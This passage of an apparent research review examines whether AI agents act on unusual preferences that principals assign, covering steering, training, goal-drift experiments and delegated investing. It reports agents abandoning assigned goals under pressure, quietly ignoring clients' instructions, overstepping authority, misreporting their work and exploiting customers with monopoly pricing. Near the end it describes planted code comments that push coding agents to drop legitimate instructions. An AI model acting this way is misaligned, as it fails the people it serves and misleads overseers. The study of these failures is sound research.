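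Their random utility formula makes this possible because it works in both directions. They had used it to infer a utility function from a model's scores. To train a model, one starts with the wanted utility function and works out what the scores should be:

ln(odds of A over B) = κ × (V_A − V_B) / T

V is the value of each portfolio, T is the temperature, and κ converts value into units of the model's scores. A larger κ makes the model more decisive without changing which portfolio it prefers.

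The calculation is short for the two portfolios from earlier, A with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 15, and B with 10 and 30. Under the formula V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²), the difference in value is:

V_A − V_B = −4 + 739 × β

With κ and T both set to 1 for illustration, different targets for β give the following probabilities.

| Target β | Attitude | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
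|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.003 | Risk-seeking | 6.8 | 13.0 | 0.2% |
| 0 | Indifferent to risk | 6.0 | 10.0 | 1.8% |
| 0.003 | Mildly risk-averse | 5.2 | 7.0 | 14% |
| 0.01 | Strongly risk-averse | 3.4 | 0.0 | 97% |

Training then adjusts the weights until the model's scores for "A" and "B" produce the target odds across many pairs of portfolios. A target of 14 per cent carries more information than the answer "B", because it also specifies how close the decision should be.

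With some popular utility functions, the difference in value between two options shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows. The formula for the odds would then predict that an extremely cautious chooser picks almost at random, when they should strongly prefer the safe option. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by using a utility function in which the difference changes by a fixed amount for each step in β, as in the equation above.

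They report that the trained model's choices matched the preset risk targets with high precision. Training thus gave much finer control than descriptions did, where choices jumped between "barely" and "slightly" risky. This model's default β varied widely with the wording of the prompt, so a demanding test would be to change the wording and see whether the trained β stays the same.

Ordinary levels of risk tolerance are common preferences, but the same arithmetic works for uncommon ones. For pure altruism, V would be the other player's payoff. For someone who wants as little money as possible, V would be the negative of the amount received. A model could be trained to match the resulting odds, as it was for risk, at least on menus like those in its training.

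A high score on portfolio menus does not show how the trained model would choose elsewhere. The model may have acquired a general attitude to risk, or it may have learned how to weigh two percentages that appear in a familiar sentence. Asking it about insurance, or about a lottery described in words, would help to distinguish these possibilities. So would letting it reason before answering, since Buchanan and Foster's task allows only a single token.

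Lu and colleagues, who had a broader aim, fine-tuned agents towards two explicit preferences, one rational and one moral, and studied them in economic games and moral dilemmas. Because GPT-4o is so cooperative by default, a textbook rational preference is a better test of training than a slightly different tolerance for risk.

### Changing a model's internal signals

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each of the model's layers passes to the next as it processes text. If some pattern in these numbers goes with risky choices, one can strengthen it partway through the layers, and the remaining layers then run as usual.

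*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares two ways of finding such a pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. The first uses a probe, which is a simple statistical classifier. The researchers ran the lottery many times with different prizes, recorded the activations at layer 48 of the model's 80 layers, and labelled each run by whether the model took the gamble. The probe learned which combination of numbers best separated the two groups, and classified new runs from the preference tasks with 82 per cent accuracy. To steer the model, the researchers added this combination to the activations:

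new activations = old activations + λ × probe direction

A positive λ pushes the model towards the gamble and a negative one pushes it towards the sure amount.

The second way uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that breaks activations down into features with readable labels. This model's autoencoder has 65,536 features. The researchers chose two related to risk, one of them labeled "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal", and amplified them.

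Both methods gave much smoother control than personas. The model began to switch to the gamble at about 75 tokens when the two features were turned up moderately, and switched at 65 to 70 with a stronger setting. The probe could place the switching point almost anywhere from 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. The researchers tried many values of λ on the lottery and kept the one that produced the switching point they wanted. This shows that the control can be finely adjusted, but not that a given λ corresponds to a particular attitude to risk in other tasks.

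The steering direction may not represent a real attitude to risk. At a switching point of 30, the steered model gives up a certain 50 tokens for an even chance of 30, just as it did with the "slightly risky" persona. The probe was trained on runs labelled by the model's answer, "safe" or "risky", so its direction may partly represent the intention to give that answer. Pushing hard enough along such a direction would make the model choose the gamble however bad it was, whereas a real attitude to risk would stop having an effect once the gamble became worse in every respect.

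The advantage over prompts also depended on the preference, and was greatest for risk, where neither personas nor examples gave gradual control. In the ultimatum game, examples with written reasoning moved the smallest offer the model would accept over a range of about 30 tokens, and the probe moved it over a similar range, from 30 to 60. Selfish players also accept low offers, so neither result shows that the model became more altruistic.

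Steering can also move a model away from its default, as when Cook and colleagues steered Gemma 3 to make fair offers. But fairness is not a rare preference. *Persona Vectors in Games* found a mismatch between models' words and their strategies, which is a reason to judge a steered model by its choices.

In the Llama study, the only evidence that steering carries over to new tasks is for creativity. A probe trained only on ideas for using a brick also made the model's ideas for staplers, paperclips and bowls more creative, as judged by GPT-5. The researchers didn't test whether steering for risk carries over. A second-price auction would be a good test, since a model with a changed attitude to risk should still bid its true value. If turning up the probe made the model overbid, as the risk-seeking persona did with Claude, steering would have made it act like a gambler without giving it a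 gambler's preference for risk.

Steering also has practical limits. It requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't normally give to users of their leading models. Steering too strongly makes the output nonsensical, and because features overlap, turning one up can change behaviour unrelated to the preference. The researchers describe choosing the right strength as more of an art than a standard procedure.

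## Why an uncommon preference might be hard to act on

Most principals can't steer or retrain a model, so they will tell it what they want. A model that reads an unusual instruction might still make the conventional choice for at least five reasons, and several may apply to the same model.

### The conventional choice is more familiar

If a model's training texts about dividing money usually end with someone keeping most of it or splitting it evenly, the model starts out more likely to produce those endings. An instruction to be altruistic makes them less likely, but they may still be more likely than an altruistic one.

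McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, framed this kind of problem with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. For a choice between two options, the rule is:

final odds = odds from familiarity × odds from the instruction

As a hypothetical example, suppose familiarity favours the conventional option 20 to 1, while the instruction favours the requested option 10 to 1. Together, they favour the conventional option 2 to 1, so the model picks it two-thirds of the time. If a clearer instruction favoured the requested option 200 to 1, the combined odds would favour that option 10 to 1, and the model would pick it about 91% of the time.

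These figures assume a temperature of 1. A lower temperature increases the lead of the more likely option, because sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At 0.7, the setting in the 2023 dictator-game experiment, a lead of 2 to 1 becomes 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 10 to 1 becomes about 27 to 1. At a temperature close to zero, a model that ignores an instruction in ten runs out of ten may still have given following it almost as much probability as ignoring it.

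McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, even on tasks with only one right answer, though they don't claim that models actually carry it out. A model with an imperfect grasp of such a task gives some probability to wrong answers, so a familiar wrong answer can end up more probable than an unfamiliar right one. If the model had mastered the task, the input would determine the answer and familiarity wouldn't matter.

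"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2, though neither is harder for someone who knows the method. Both models did much better with a shift of 13. When GPT-4 decoded a message with a shift of 12, another rare shift, it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

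| GPT-4's task | What varied | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | How probable the right answer is as text | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How probable the right answer is as text | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in a simple cipher | How probable the original message is as text | 21% | 11% |

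In the decoding and reversing tasks, the instruction stayed the same and only the right answer became more unusual. An ordinary preference can also require an unusual choice. Equality is a common goal, but in one of the dictator games it required the model to leave both players with nothing, and two models did not choose that option.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, found a similar pattern when they changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks for GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. One task was addition in unusual bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. The models did best in base 10. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases, but large gaps remained for bases 9, 11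 and 16.

All of these models are obsolete, and training models to reason has changed the results. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks compared. On one task, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100 per cent of the time and from the second letters 99.9 per cent of the time.

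The gap reappeared on harder tasks. o1-preview was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also wrote far more reasoning for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, although it got nearly all of both right. Rarity may therefore increase the amount of reasoning a model writes before it reduces accuracy, and this effect would not show up in an experiment that measures only accuracy.

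This explanation is hard to apply to preferences, partly because nobody knows how rare they are in the relevant text, whereas McCoy and colleagues could estimate how often each cipher appears online. GPT-4 also followed an altruistic preference without error in the dictator game, the same year it decoded only 13 per cent of improbable messages. Familiarity matters when a model is unsure, and a model is unlikely to be unsure whether $500 is more than $100. If rarity is the cause, a capable model should have trouble with an uncommon preference mainly when the decision is hard for other reasons.

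### Post-training favours typical answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate models' answers for post-training systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They found this bias in datasets of human ratings and concluded that it plays a central role in mode collapse, where a model keeps giving the same few answers. If they are right, post-training might make models favour the conventional choice more than pretraining alone would.

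A little algebra shows how this could happen. A common form of this training rewards highly rated answers but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. The ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(rating / b)

Here b is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of a × ln(old probability) for familiarity. The odds between the answers then become:

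new odds = old odds^(1 + a/b)

If a equals b, this squares the odds. A model that favoured the conventional option by 2 to 1 would now favour it by 4 to 1, and so choose it 80 per cent of the time instead of 67. But a model that favoured the instructed option by 10 to 1 would now favour it by 100 to 1. If what seems familiar to raters depends on the instruction, typicality bias strengthens whichever option the model already favoured. It would generally work against uncommon preferences only if raters liked conventional answers regardless of the instruction.

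An uncommon preference might be hard to act on even if raters are unbiased. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites work by Slocum and colleagues (2025) showing that training with this kind of penalty can amplify dominant preferences. A view that most raters share could then become even more common in the model's responses.

A model's trained character may also influence its choices, whatever preference a principal assigns. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) studied agents that were meant to represent particular people. The match was mixed, and was better "when the agent description mattered less", as one would expect if the agents gave similar answers whoever they represented. The paper suggests that the cause may be strong regularities in the training text, post-training for qualities such as helpfulness,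 balance and reasonableness, or both, but its results can't separate the two. The survey comparison described earlier, in which tuned models usually gave kinder answers than base models, is better evidence for an effect of post-training.

The loss of variety doesn't seem inevitable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined 13 models from the Olmo 3 family, whose developers have published versions from every stage of training. The same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained small models on an artificial language with known probabilities. The models' output could be too concentrated or too varied, depending partly on how many examples they had seen.

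Writing with less variety is also a different problem from making conventional choices. A principal who assigns altruism wants the model to choose the altruistic option every time, so a lack of variety is ideal if the model's answer is right. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it judged other texts. Choosing between two options is arguably more like judging a text than writing one.

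Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions. In the invented example, it might double the advantage of the conventional option from 20 to 40 but raise the force of the instruction from 10 to 400. The model, which usually ignored the instruction before, would then follow it ten times out of eleven. This would fit the 2024 persona study, in which models trained with human feedback did better than models trained only on example answers.

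### The model attaches the goal to the wrong numbers

To act on altruism, a model has to find the recipient's income in each option, compare the two amounts and name the option with the larger one. A model that can explain what altruism means may still make a mistake at one of these steps. If such mistakes are the problem, errors should increase with the number of steps, however common the preference is. They should mostly disappear if the prompt states what each option is worth to the model, for example 500 for option A and 100 for option B.

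Fan and colleagues blamed problems of this kind for the two wrong answers they examined. They suggested that explaining uncommon preferences more explicitly and specifically might help, but didn't test this.

To separate misunderstanding from poor execution, Wu and colleagues paired each changed task with a much simpler question that depended on the same change. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, so the right answer after 18 would be 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the full tasks. In one task, they asked it for code to draw a house upside down, with a line at the top of the picture as the check. It put the line in the right place but drew the house upright.

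There is more recent evidence from a small reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had it move through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used its activations to estimate where it believed it was, and its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated:

belief-action gap = value of the best move, given its beliefs − value of the move it made

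The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three documented cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. A model may therefore fail to act on information it demonstrably has.

The size of the gap is less certain, because some of it may come from poor estimates of what the model valued. Those estimates predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, while guessing among the four directions would get 25 per cent right. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

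This explanation can't easily account for GPT-3's failure under altruism in the 2023 experiment, since altruism takes no more steps than self-interest, which GPT-3 followed perfectly. Models probably have more practice at linking "maximise income" to the chooser's own income, which could explain the difference. But that would make rarity the underlying cause, and the mix-up with numbers only the way rarity leads to the failure.

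### The model guesses that the user meant something else

People make mistakes in their instructions, and a good assistant allows for this. Suppose that three in four users who tell a negotiating agent to maximise the other side's income have mixed up the names. An agent that ignored the literal wording would then give more users what they wanted than one that obeyed it. An experimenter would count its choice as an error, even though it was a sensible response to an uncertain instruction.

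If this account is right, a model's reasoning should mention a possible mistake, and the model should follow the instruction once the user confirms that it is deliberate. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on both points. The researchers made small changes to well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. One puzzle asks how many rabbits a pair will produce, and the usual answer is the Fibonacci sequence. In the new version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model decided that this must mean "temporarily infertile" and worked out the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle was described as not being the Tower of Hanoi, and a model took this for a typing error.

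The next table gives the share of correct answers on the 80 puzzles, counting only replies that another model judged to show awareness of the changed condition.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% |

With reasoning, Qwen3-32B identified the changed condition in 96 per cent of replies, up from 84 per cent without it, but followed the condition far less often. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and Gemini's result shows that even in 2025 reasoning did not necessarily worsen performance.

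This result may differ from the improvement that McCoy and colleagues found in o1-preview because the tasks are different. A rare cipher has to be decoded step by step, so careful work leads to the right answer. The changed puzzles often have a trivial answer, and a model that reasons at length has more chances to reject it. Long reasoning may therefore help when an uncommon preference requires calculation and hurt when the preference makes the choice obvious but odd.

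Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the problems contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions. On the changed problems from one competition, three versions of this hint raised the model's score from 33 per cent to between 38 and 45 per cent. The margins of error were around 7 points, so even the largest improvement is uncertain. The model scored 75 per cent on the original problems.

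If the model had only been making a reasonable guess about the user's intentions, a plain denial should have helped more than it did. A sensible reader also wouldn't assume that someone who wrote "permanently" meant "temporarily". The model may mention typing errors to justify returning to a familiar solution, which would again point to familiarity as the cause. A reasonable guess about intentions is a more plausible explanation in a real negotiation, where strange instructions often are mistakes, than in a puzzle or game whose prompt spells out an unusual rule.

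### The instruction fades during a long task

A principal usually states a preference once, at the start. As the task goes on, the model's context fills with new options, results and its own earlier reasoning, so the instruction makes up a smaller share of it. The model could then start by choosing correctly and later drift back to conventional choices. If it had even a 1 per cent chance of permanently dropping the instruction at each step, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of still following it after 100 steps.

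The evidence that uncommon preferences are hard to act on is mostly indirect. Jang and colleagues gave models changed versions of famous problems, divided the models' reasoning into paragraphs, and checked whether each paragraph was closer to a solution of the changed problem or of the original. In reasoning that led to wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution rose as the reasoning continued. The accuracy of the final answers fell little until this share passed about 40 per cent. Models also tended to focus on part of their instructions, typically a later or more prominent part, so they would be more likely to neglect a preference stated once at the beginning.

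Okcu and colleagues found that recent text strongly influenced gpt-oss-20b. When they inserted part of the model's reasoning from a different decision, its next move followed the inserted text. A few paragraphs of conventional reasoning might therefore be enough to produce a conventional choice, even with the original instruction still in the context.

However, models can also stick to early text. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models would revise a conclusion that normally holds when they learned of an exception. In one type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43 per cent of the conversations where the right answer had changed. In another type it did so in only 5 per cent, and GPT-5-mini rarely did so in either. These models were keeping their own earlier answers, and may treat a user's instruction differently. But if a model misreads a preference when making its first choice,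 it may repeat the mistake for the rest of the task, even if it has not forgotten the preference.

Fading can't explain why GPT-3 failed in the dictator game, which consisted of a single choice. It might help explain why models' choices from simple menus didn't reliably predict their play over several rounds, but those games were also harder because they required planning ahead.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

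An experimenter could hold the arithmetic constant and vary only how common the goal is:

| Calculation | More common goal | Less common goal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one amount in each option | Get as much as possible | Get as little as possible |
| Add two amounts | Make the total as large as possible | Make the total as small as possible |
| Subtract one amount from the other | Finish as far ahead as possible | Finish as far behind as possible |

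If rarity is the problem, the model should do worse on the right-hand goal in every row. If the number of steps is the problem, the two goals in a row should be about equally hard, and both should get harder when the model has to add or subtract. The model may also be less practised at picking the smaller of two numbers, so the experimenter should also give it plain lists of numbers, with no players or money, and ask for the smallest. This would serve the same purpose as Wu and colleagues' simple questions about base 9.

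Invented names can show whether the meaning of a preference makes it hard to act on. Yechiam and Tarabeih's study used the names Tenits and Tanas. People preferred Tenits in half of the runs and Tanas in the other half, so the sound of the names couldn't explain the results. An experimenter could similarly tell a language model that a "Velan" player always picks the option with the higher second number and a "Morik" player the option with the higher first number, then swap the names in half of the runs. Other runs would call the second number the recipient's income, and a third set would also describe always picking the higher second number as altruism.

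If a model follows the Velan rule but fails when the second number becomes someone's income, it can evidently handle the numbers, so its difficulty must come from what they represent. The cause could be how people usually write about sharing money, the model's trained character, or doubt about whether the user is serious. If the model also fails at the Velan rule, it probably can't consistently apply the rule to the right column.

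Comparing a base model with its later versions would separate the influence of the pretraining text from that of post-training. Olmo 3 is suitable because every stage is available. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the experimenter should give every version the same passage to continue. The passage could describe a player's rule and a pair of options, ending just before the player's choice. The scores for "A" and "B" then give the odds. If a model favours the conventional option by 20 to 1 without the rule and by 2 to 1 with it, the rule has reduced the odds by a factor of 10. If rarity in text is the cause, the base model should already strongly favour the conventional option. If post-training is the cause, that tendency should grow at a later stage, or the rule should change the odds by a smaller factor.

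To test whether models treat an uncommon preference as the user's mistake, an experimenter could add a confirmation and a reason to the prompt, such as "This is deliberate. I want my sister to get as much of the inheritance as possible." Separate runs could instead state what each option is worth under the preference. The confirmation should help if a model treats the preference as a mistake, and the stated values should help if it converts the goal into numbers badly. But stating the values also makes a mistake by the user less likely, so an improvement in those runs would not by itself show which problem the model had. The experimenter would also need to make the same additions to prompts with ordinary goals, because any extra emphasis might improve a model's choices.

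For long tasks, the experimenter could present the same menu in rounds 1 and 50, with a reminder of the preference just before round 50 in half of the runs. The comparison should include a common preference that differs from the model's default, such as self-interest for a model that normally shares. If the model drifts away from self-interest just as quickly, rarity isn't causing the drift. The experimenter could also replace any wrong choices in the record of earlier rounds with correct ones. If the model then chose correctly in round 50 without a reminder, it had probably been copying its past mistakes.

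## What this means for agents that act on someone's behalf

Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI agent to invest $100,000. Her pension covers her needs, and she is leaving the money to a large charity. Her gift will be a tiny part of the charity's budget, so each extra dollar will do about as much good as the one before. She therefore wants the highest expected return, whatever the risk. Few people invest this way. In Buchanan and Foster's formula, V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²), her β is 0, while the defaults of the twelve models they tested ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011.

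The agent has to choose between a portfolio that returns 6 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 10, and one that returns 7 per cent with a standard deviation of 25. The teacher would choose the riskier one. With Qwen 3 8B's default β of 0.0031, the safer portfolio is worth 5.6 and the riskier one 4.9, so an agent that reverted to this default would choose the safer one. After 20 years, the expected value of her gift would be about $321,000 instead of $387,000. She might never notice the difference, because she could take the steady returns as a sign that the agent was managing the money well.

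### Where the preference can get lost

The teacher may state her preference unclearly. If she writes that she is "comfortable with risk", she could mean that she tolerates a few bad years or that she enjoys gambling. Even a careful statement leaves gaps because, as Buchanan and Foster point out, nobody can specify in advance what they would want in every situation an agent will face.

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) shows how much the statement of a goal matters even when the goal is simple. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota Camry with other participants' agents. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal, because each participant's bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won. Participants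 could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating directly with each other. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions, which the agents never saw, explained about 17 per cent of the variation, and a numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63 per cent. Using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write instructions that serve one's goal "machine fluency". The goal was ordinary self-interest, so the experiment tests how well people instruct agents, not whether agents follow unusual preferences. But if people differ this much in explaining that they want a good price, they will probably differ at least as much in explaining something rarer. Ellis and Huang found that written instructions worked worst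 for people whose choices departed most from expected utility.

The agent may also misinterpret a reasonable statement. It might read "ignore risk" as "take risks" and choose a volatile portfolio with a lower return, much as Llama-3.3-70B chose a hopeless gamble when its persona was "slightly risky".

Finally, the agent may understand the preference and still choose something else. In their grid-world study of gpt-oss-20b, Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to name a move. The move it named typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the forced choice had almost always settled before that, typically about 520 tokens earlier. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its moves rather than assigning them. But if the teacher's agent works the same way, much of the reasoning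 she reads may come after the agent has settled on a portfolio.

### Who bears the errors

Suppose an agent has 100 clients. Ninety have the same attitude to risk as the agent's default, and ten are like the teacher. In one decision out of five, the agent ignores the client's instructions and follows its default. The ninety lose nothing, because they would have chosen the default themselves. The ten get the wrong portfolio in a fifth of the decisions where their preference differs from the default. If their preference differs in every decision, the agent is right 98 per cent of the time across all clients but only 80 per cent of the time for these ten. A developer who looks only at the average will overestimate how well the agent serves clients with unusual preferences.

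The cost can also grow faster than the distance between a client and the default. Suppose clients divide their savings between a safe account and a fund that returns 4 percentage points more on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If we ignore the small μ² term in the formula, putting a share s of the savings in the fund adds this much value:

4 × s − β × 400 × s²

The best share to put in the fund is 0.005 / β, so an agent that uses a default β of 0.005 puts everything in it. A client who should have had 75 per cent in the fund loses the equivalent of 0.17 percentage points of return a year. A client who should have had 50 per cent loses the equivalent of 1 percentage point, six times as much, though the agent's allocation is only twice as far from the right one.

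Clients may find such errors hard to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, such as overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures, and the ones users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are users' impressions, and the Reddit posts came largely from people who use agents for programming. But an investor has even less evidence of an error than a programmer does, because faulty code may stop working.

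### One default across a market

A shared default can also hurt clients with ordinary preferences. Suppose a cautious client and a bold client each own five shares with an expected value of $110 each. The bold client wants to hold one share for every dollar the price is below $110, and the cautious client wants one share for every $4. At $102, the bold client wants eight shares and the cautious client wants two, so the cautious client sells three shares to the bold one, and both are better off.

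Now suppose both clients' agents use the cautious default. Together they want to hold all ten shares at a price of $90, and at that price each agent wants exactly five, so neither trades. The bold client misses a profitable purchase, and the cautious client keeps three shares they would have been glad to sell, even though their own agent represented them perfectly.

Buchanan and Foster argue that when many people delegate choices in the same market, a model's default attitude to risk affects how the market allocates resources. They measured the defaults but not the market effects. The defaults differ almost fourfold between models, so this effect should be largest where most agents run on the same model. The car negotiations are evidence against this, since the agents' results didn't become more uniform. However, those participants wrote detailed instructions about what their agents were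 deciding, and defaults matter most for decisions the instructions don't cover.

Shared errors also add up, while independent ones mostly cancel. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that automation lets companies bargain with suppliers that would be too expensive to negotiate with one by one, which multiplies both the gains and any systematic mistakes. Suppose an agent's error on each of 1,000 contracts is independently and equally likely to gain or lose $100. The total is typically within about $3,000 of zero. If the agent instead gives away $100 every time because of its default, the company loses $100,000.

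### Keeping a goal over many steps

The teacher's agent may manage her money for years. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep their goals in a simulated investment fund. The agent's assigned goal was either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio or to maximise profit, and each stock suited only one of these goals. The agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

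The researchers measured drift as the share of the budget that an agent put into the right stocks without this pressure, minus the share with it. An agent whose share fell from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions.

Agents abandoned profit more readily than the other goal. Profit is the more conventional goal for a fund manager, so a pull towards the usual goals of finance can't explain the difference. Training that made the models considerate might explain it, and appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked better than blunt demands. But the two sets of messages also differed, and one may have been more persuasive. Telling an agent that it had only one goal and should completely ignore the other greatly reduced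 the drift.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents drift mainly because they copy their own past behaviour, and less because the original instruction is far back, although most of the correlations behind this weren't statistically significant. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

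*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though developers have since released stronger ones. The tested models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds when pressured to abandon profit, but they were less reliable when they took over from a weaker agent. After reading the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

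Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini returned fully to its goal only when told explicitly that the whole budget counted, including stocks the fund already held. The teacher could have the same problem if she took over an account full of cautious investments and told her agent to seek the highest return. The agent might invest new money as she wished and leave the old money where it was.

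A client might also change her mind. Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profit for 15 rounds, then edited the original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. The edit didn't come with a new message, so a client who changes an instruction would be wise to tell the agent.

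These experiments test whether an agent keeps following an instruction. Every stock either fits the instruction or doesn't, so the agent never has to decide how much profit to give up for a given cut in emissions. The experiments therefore can't measure how well an agent would act for a client who cares about both profit and emissions.

### Agents that should know when to stop

Some clients want a certain amount of something and no more. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on tasks with this structure. In each of 100 rounds, a model chose how much of a resource to consume to keep a level near its target, while random events moved the level up or down by a few units. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of that distance.

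Both models usually succeeded with one target. With two separate targets, they often did well for dozens of rounds before pushing one level far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. In the second-to-last round, it earned 325 points by consuming another 325 units, but the penalty was about 110,000.

In another task, the models divided 10 units per round between two goods. Each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before, and the models lost points for letting the totals grow apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even divisions but put all 10 units into the same good from round 11 onwards. The penalty in the final round alone was about 460 points, more than the roughly 337 points an even division would have earned from the goods in the entire run. A hint that the model should balance the two goods helped but didn't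 prevent all such failures.

This comes closer to testing a preference than the investment fund does, because the models had to judge how much was enough and how to trade one good against another. Their early success suggests that they understood the task, and copying their own recent choices may have caused the later failures, as in the fund. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures by reading the records and don't report how often each model failed. Both models are small and old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current ones, so it is too early to conclude that a current agent would do the same with a client's savings.

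### Is the pull towards ordinary preferences a fault?

Menon and colleagues also had agents manage the queue in an emergency room. The agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how ill each patient was. Critical patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying in each round, and the agents received messages urging them to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the share of insured-uninsured pairs that the agent put in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one pair in the wrong order would give a score of 0.25.

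Most of the newer models stuck to the insurance rule. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. These two did badly by the study's measure, but many people would rather have a hospital run by an agent that drifted from the rule. This is the best argument for a pull towards conventional preferences. Such a pull can reduce the harm from a cruel instruction that a model has failed to refuse, or from an unusual instruction that a user gives by mistake.

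The argument against it is that unusual preferences are often harmless. The teacher, for example, hurts nobody by ignoring risk. Ordinary preferences can do harm, as when GPT-4o pursued profit by charging customers close to monopoly prices. The pull is also an unreliable safeguard, since most models in the emergency room case didn't show it when doing so would have saved lives.

Other people can also exploit an agent's pull toward certain values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily broke instructions that went against these values but were more reluctant to abandon the values. Someone able to add comments to the code could therefore invent a security problem to make an agent ignore its legitimate instructions. Comments could also push agents into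 violating safety-related values, despite this pull.

An agent can avoid much of this conflict by being open about it. If it refuses to rank patients by insurance, the hospital knows its rule isn't being followed, and the patients are no worse off than with an agent that quietly ignored the rule. If it doubts that the teacher wants to ignore risk, it can ask her. The most objectionable agent is one that accepts her instruction and then invests for a more typical client.

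### Training unusual preferences for safety

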